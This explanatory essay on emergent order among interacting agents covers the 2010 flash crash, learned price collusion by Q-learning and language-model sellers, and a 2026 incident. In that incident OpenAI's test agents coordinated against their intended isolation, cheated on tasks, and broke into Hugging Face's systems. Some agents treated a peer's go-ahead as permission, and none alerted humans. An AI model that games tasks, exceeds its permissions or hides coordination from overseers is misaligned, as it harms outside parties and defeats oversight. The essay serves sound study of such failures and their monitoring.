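Some conditions appear only once a system is in use. In an open system, they can change without anyone touching the designer's code, because other people add agents or alter their own. Valckenaers, Van Brussel and colleagues (2002), in *On the Design of Complex Emergent Systems*, point out that designers often can't coordinate with the makers of the other parts, some of which don't exist yet. In one of their examples, engineers reused a rocket's navigation program without anyone noticing that it could handle only the accelerations of the rocket it was written for, and the first rocket of the next generation crashed.

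Edmonds and Bryson's records of tested conditions would help here. If a company has tested a market with up to 200 trading agents and never more than 30% from one supplier, it can set an alarm for when either number goes higher. The alarm would mean that the test results no longer covered the market, even if nothing had gone wrong. The number of agents matters even if the newcomers are copies of agents already in use, because populations of language-model agents can settle on different conventions at different sizes. It is sensible to start with a trial of a few agents and expand gradually, but the company has to keep checking as the market grows.

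The company also needs to monitor the collective outcome, because it won't think of every condition that matters. How quickly it notices a change depends on how much the system is used. Suppose 0.1% of transactions normally fail, and a new kind of agent raises this to 0.3%. With 10,000 transactions a day, the company would see about 30 failures on the first day instead of the usual 10, far more than chance would explain. With 100 transactions a day, the company would need about 100 days to collect the same evidence.

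Monitoring detects a failure only after it has happened, so it is no substitute for a barrier when a single failure would be disastrous. Monitoring also requires some way to intervene. The robots in *Discovery and Deployment of Emergent Robot Swarm Behaviors via Representation Learning* act only on what they sense locally, but a central server let the researchers stop the whole swarm in an emergency or send it new controllers. The operator of an open market can't reprogram other people's agents, but it can suspend trading, limit the size of orders or stop admitting new agents.

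Slower problems call for changes to the design, which can become very expensive. Valckenaers and colleagues give the example of Europe's national railways, which chose different track widths and power supplies before anyone tried to run trains across the continent. A railway has to choose a track width, but its engineers don't have to write that width into the control software, where it would be one more thing to change later.

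## When has an unplanned order surprised its designers?

Monitoring a system after release helps only if people notice problems in time. They may have only minutes to notice one in a market crash, and they can miss a harmful but stable pattern for years.

### The flash crash of 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell by nearly 1,000 points within minutes. It recovered quickly and ended the day down 348 points, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010). That September, staff of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published the official explanation in *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

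In their account, the trouble began with one large order. An investment firm wanted to protect its shares against a falling market by selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, futures whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports that the selling program sold 9% as many contracts each minute as the whole market had traded in the minute before, regardless of price or time.

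This rule is sensible if high trading volume means that many investors want to buy. But many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, whose programs trade within fractions of a second and try to hold few contracts at any time. *The Flash Crash* counts only 16 of them among that day's 15,422 traders. When they had bought more contracts than they wanted, they resold them, often to each other.

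FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes the official report's finding that high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts in about 15 seconds shortly after 2:45 p.m. but ended up with only about 200 more than before. The selling program could not distinguish these trades from purchases by investors, so its rule required it to sell another 2,430 contracts in response.

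The program's own sales could also feed back into its rule. Suppose that other people trade 20,000 contracts a minute, and that each contract the program sells changes hands h times within the minute. If the program sells S contracts in one minute, then in the next it sells

0.09 × (20,000 + hS).

Sales settle at just under 2,000 contracts a minute if h is 1, at about 3,300 if h is 5, and at 18,000 if h is 10. If h is 12, they keep growing until the order is complete. A rule that is harmless in a calm market can therefore be dangerous when traders pass contracts around quickly.

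The E-Mini fell by about 3% in the four minutes before 2:45 and by another 1.7% during those 15 seconds. Orders to buy it had shrunk to $58 million, from $6 billion at the start of the day. The exchange's software then paused trading in the E-Mini for five seconds, and the price began to recover.

Many firms had stopped trading as a precaution, which made sense for each of them but left hardly any buyers for individual shares. Finextra's *Flash in the pan?* notes that some securities then traded at absurd prices. A few sold for a penny and others for $100,000, and the exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades.

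### Who caused it?

FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* reports that Waddell & Reed, the firm behind the order, denied that its trades had been disruptive. About 250 firms traded the E-Mini between 2 and 3 p.m., and the 75,000 contracts were only about 1.5% of that day's volume. The company that runs the exchange added that the program sold more than half of the contracts after the price had started to recover.

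But the way the firm sold the contracts seems to have mattered. In the year before the crash, it had taken more than five hours to sell the same number, using methods that considered price and time as well as volume. On 6 May it took about 20 minutes. According to the official report, investors who were reducing their holdings sold about 80,000 contracts during the decline, and the program accounted for about 35,000 of them. Investors who were increasing their holdings bought about 50,000, so they could have absorbed the other 45,000. This calculation is rough because others would have traded differently without the program, but it suggests that the order was enough to set off the crash when traders were already nervous.

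In 2015, US authorities also accused a trader in London, Navinder Sarao, of contributing to the crash. He had placed large sell orders that he intended to cancel, which made it look as if more people wanted to sell. He pleaded guilty to manipulating the market. It is unclear how much he contributed to the crash, because he had switched off his program shortly before the steepest fall.

Regulators responded mainly with circuit breakers, rules that stop trading automatically when prices move too far. From June 2010, exchanges paused trading in a large company's shares for five minutes if the price moved 10% within five minutes. In 2013, they began to replace this with a system that blocks trades outside a moving price band. Regulators also lowered the threshold for halting the whole market. The old rule required a 10% fall in the Dow, which had fallen about 9% at its lowest point in the 2010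 crash. Trading now stops for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7%, a threshold the 2010 crash would have triggered.

A circuit breaker can halt trading even if nobody knows why prices are falling, which gives slower investors time to notice that shares have become cheap. But a pause in one security can also affect others. On 24 August 2015, exchanges paused trading almost 1,300 times, mostly in funds that hold many different shares. Traders struggled to value these funds, partly because some of the shares in them weren't trading either.

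### Programs that learn to keep prices high

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) studies a much calmer market, in which two programs sell similar products. In each period, each program chooses one of 15 prices without seeing the other's current choice. Each unit costs 1 to supply. If the sellers competed for current profit alone, they would charge about 1.47, while a monopolist that owned both products would charge about 1.9.

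The programs receive no instruction to collude and can't communicate. Each one has a table that lists a value for every possible price, given the two prices charged in the previous period. That makes 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 entries. The value is an estimate of how much the program will earn, now and later, if it charges that price. After each period, the program updates the entry it has just used:

new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit + δ × best value in the next period)

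Here α sets how fast the program learns, and δ sets the weight it gives to future profits. This method is called Q-learning. The programs choose prices at random at first, then increasingly choose the price with the highest value in the table.

To see how this can discourage price cuts, suppose that both sellers charge a high price and earn 10 per period, and that δ is 0.95. Continuing this way is worth 200, because 10 + 0.95 × 200 = 200. A seller that cuts its price earns 13 in the current period. If the other seller ignored the cut, the periods that follow would still be worth 200, so the cut would be worth 13 + 0.95 × 200 = 203, which is more than 200. But if the other seller also cuts its price, the periods that follow might be worth only 190. The cut is then worth 13 + 0.95 × 190 = 193.5, so the seller's program does better by keeping its price high.

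When one program cuts its price, the other lowers its price too, because its table gives a lower price the highest value after a rival's cut. Neither program contains a rule for punishing price cuts. Both have only recorded what happened when they tried different prices.

Calvano and his colleagues measured the programs' profits on a scale from 0% (competitive profits) to 100% (monopoly profits). The programs reached between 70% and 90%, depending on how fast they learned and how much they experimented. High profits alone don't prove collusion, though, since the programs might just have failed to discover that cutting prices would be profitable.

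The researchers tested this by forcing one program to cut its price for a single period after both had finished learning. The other program cut its price in the next period, and both usually returned to their old prices within five to seven periods. If both had been charging 1.78, for example, the other program dropped to about 1.54, however large the first cut had been. The first cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases and cost the program that made it about 3% to 4% of its long-run profits. After a small cut, both prices fell below the price the first program had been forced to charge, which fits punishment better than a simple drift back to their usual prices.

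Programs set to give future profits little weight (δ = 0.35) reached only 16% on the same scale, and up to 12 of those 16 points could reflect the limited choice of prices. Adding sellers weakened collusion but didn't end it, with profits still reaching 64% with three sellers and 56% with four.

### Does the result depend on the learning method?

The programs learned slowly, taking an average of 850,000 periods to settle on a strategy with typical settings. If each period lasted five minutes, that would be about eight years. Calvano and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that profits begin to rise much earlier and that firms could train their programs in a simulation first.

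Such training would be of limited help, because the programs learn to coordinate with a particular partner. When the researchers paired trained programs with new partners, the profit measure fell from 85% to about 20%. It then recovered to somewhat below its old level in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

A more serious objection is that the result depends on what the programs learn from each period. Q-learning updates only the entry for the price the program charged. In 2022, the economists John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes simulated programs that also calculated what they would have earned at every other price. Whenever prices are high, this calculation shows that a slightly lower price would have earned more, and in these simulations prices stayed close to the competitive level. Letting programs learn therefore does not always lead to high prices, but sellers choose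 their own software and have little reason to choose a method that lowers their profits.

Language models avoid the problem of slow learning because they start with a good deal of information about pricing. In 2024, Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer tested pricing agents that ran on GPT-4, which is now several generations old. Instructed to maximise long-run profit, the agents were charging well above the competitive price within 300 periods. Small changes in the prompt's wording affected how far above it they went. Language models also divided markets between them in the Cournot experiment, though an institution with monitoring and fines reduced the practice.

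It is harder to find out what happens in real markets, because firms rarely reveal how their software works. Pricing software is common. Calvano and colleagues cite a study of over 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon, in which more than a third of the sellers had automated their pricing by 2015. Stephanie Assad and her colleagues studied German petrol stations. They could not observe the stations' software directly, so they inferred from price changes which stations had adopted pricing software. Where two stations competed with each other, profit margins rose only if both had apparently adopted it, which fits the simulations.

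Competition law mostly targets explicit agreements, on the assumption that rivals find it very hard to keep prices high without one. The simulated sellers kept prices high by reacting to each other's prices. This outcome is a social order in Castelfranchi's broad sense, since it is stable, it is no accident and it serves the sellers. Drivers in Braess's network would all be better off if they left their equilibrium together, but these sellers have no such reason to change. Only the buyers lose, and they have no say in the prices.

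### Agents that were supposed to work alone

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, gave each a task and tried to isolate them from one another. Some of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models.

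On 8 July, one agent concluded that it could not solve its task in the intended way and left a request for help where other agents could read it. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what followed in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined in breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

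The agents divided up the work. Some looked for weaknesses, some searched for passwords and others coordinated. One agent with a large computing budget became an organiser and sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Agents often passed on parts of their assignments. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with this organiser.

The agents also developed conventions haphazardly, as the history of personal mailboxes shows. On 9 July, one agent created a mailbox and announced it, but nobody ever used it. About five hours later, another agent, apparently unaware of the first mailbox, set one up because the main message board had become too crowded. It tried to reply to a colleague's mailbox, found that the colleague didn't have one, and posted on the main board as usual. Other agents began to copy the idea the next day, and Wijk and colleagues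 eventually counted more than 19,000 messages that used mailboxes.

Other conventions let agents veto a plan or ask the group to wait. These could restrain the group, as when one agent proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, another vetoed the idea as manipulative, and the first dropped it. But agents could also use them to override each other's doubts. OpenAI describes an agent that stopped because it had no permission to interfere with Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and continued.

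Almost all of this effort was unnecessary. Within hours, the agents had found a way to cheat that gave them the correct answers, but they had read a research paper about the test and concluded that the scoring program would also check how they got those answers. Much of their later work, including the break-in, aimed to get past this check or learn more about it. OpenAI's scoring program made no such check, so the agents could have submitted their answers on the first day.

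Some agents even risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. The episode is an odd case for Castelfranchi's definition of social order because the pattern was not accidental, but it served only what the agents wrongly believed to be in their interest.

### Explanations from inside and outside

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described more than 17,000 recorded events from an intrusion and concluded that a system of autonomous agents had carried it out. The company did not know which model the attacker had used, and suggested either a commercial model with its safeguards disabled or an unrestricted open one. That was a natural guess, since an organised campaign usually has somebody behind it. On 20 July, OpenAI traced the activity to its own tests and said that no human had directed it.

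OpenAI gives several causes. Training had sometimes rewarded agents for cheating, and they rarely gave up on tasks that seemed impossible. They also adopted goals from one another too readily. OpenAI had trained its models to work in teams on some tasks, and it believes they carried this habit over to tasks where they should have worked alone. The company also had software for monitoring agents' reasoning, but did not run it on these tests.

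The explanation about teamwork comes only from OpenAI, because the independent investigators did not examine how training had led to the behaviour. They had six days on site and about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they relied heavily on AI agents to read them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5% of the agents involved in the attack. Wijk and colleagues caught several errors in the analysis and expect that others remain. Their main figures are probably sound, but their findings about agents' motives are less certain.

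OpenAI's mistake was to treat tens of thousands of agents as separate tests. Suppose each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way to leave messages for others. A trial with 100 agents would have only a 1% chance of revealing the problem. With 20,000 agents, the chance that at least one finds a way is

1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86%.

If the agents really were separate, about two of them would be expected to find it, and the damage would be limited. But once the first agent leaves a message, the others only have to notice that message. Törnberg compares this to human organisations, where informal practices can drift away from the formal structure.

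Some agents refused to take part, and a few took destructive action to prevent a transfer of private data, but they did not stop the group. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board while the attack was growing joined in. A search of the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did.

### Which of these could people have foreseen?

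*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) distinguishes sudden catastrophes from slow processes that do large-scale damage. The flash crash was sudden and immediately visible in share prices. Collusion between pricing programs is slow, and customers may never find out because prices stay steady and the programs send no messages. The OpenAI episode had features of both, because agents had been leaving each other messages in training since 12 May, almost ten weeks before a security alert led OpenAI to uncover the attack.

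Nobody could have predicted the day of the flash crash or how far prices would fall, but the general mechanism was familiar. After the much larger crash of October 1987, the CFTC (1988) examined a "cascade theory", in which automatic selling lowers prices and so triggers more automatic selling. The regulator doubted that this explained the 1987 crash, partly because it could account for at most a brief disturbance. The 2010 crash can fairly be described as one. A simulation with a seller that followed trading volume and a few fast traders that refused to hold many contracts could probably have revealed the danger, if the seller had realised that its rule needed testing against other people's programs.

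People foresaw that pricing programs might collude. Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak simulated Q-learning sellers in 2008 and found that they restricted output, which raised prices. It was unclear whether this was collusion, because sellers with no memory of past behaviour, which therefore could not punish it, restricted output even more. By 2018, legal scholars had written about the risk and competition authorities were discussing it. Game theory had long shown that sellers who meet repeatedly can sustain high prices, but not that simple programs would learn to do so. Calvano and colleagues thought the interactions were too complex to analyse without simulation. Even simulation couldn't predict the exact prices, because the same two programs settled on different prices in different runs. Both ended up charging the same constant price in only 28% of runs.

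Regulators could also test pricing programs by simulation, which was never possible with human managers. They could require a firm to hand over its program, then run it in a copy of the market and force a rival's price down for one period, as the researchers did.

The OpenAI case was the easiest to foresee, because it had already happened on a smaller scale. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board. In early July, heavy traffic from the agents caused an outage, and the security team rebuilt the affected service. The rebuild erased the messages, but the people running the response did not know about the board or understand its significance. By 8 July, new agents had created another board. The agent that founded the main board that evening did not know that others had started one a few hours earlier.

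When agents invent the same thing several times without knowing of each other's attempts, the invention is a predictable result of their circumstances. Erasing the messages did not change those circumstances, because the tasks were still impossible and the agents still shared a service. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring software would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It now requires such monitoring whenever it trains or tests similarly capable models with access to tools. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity.
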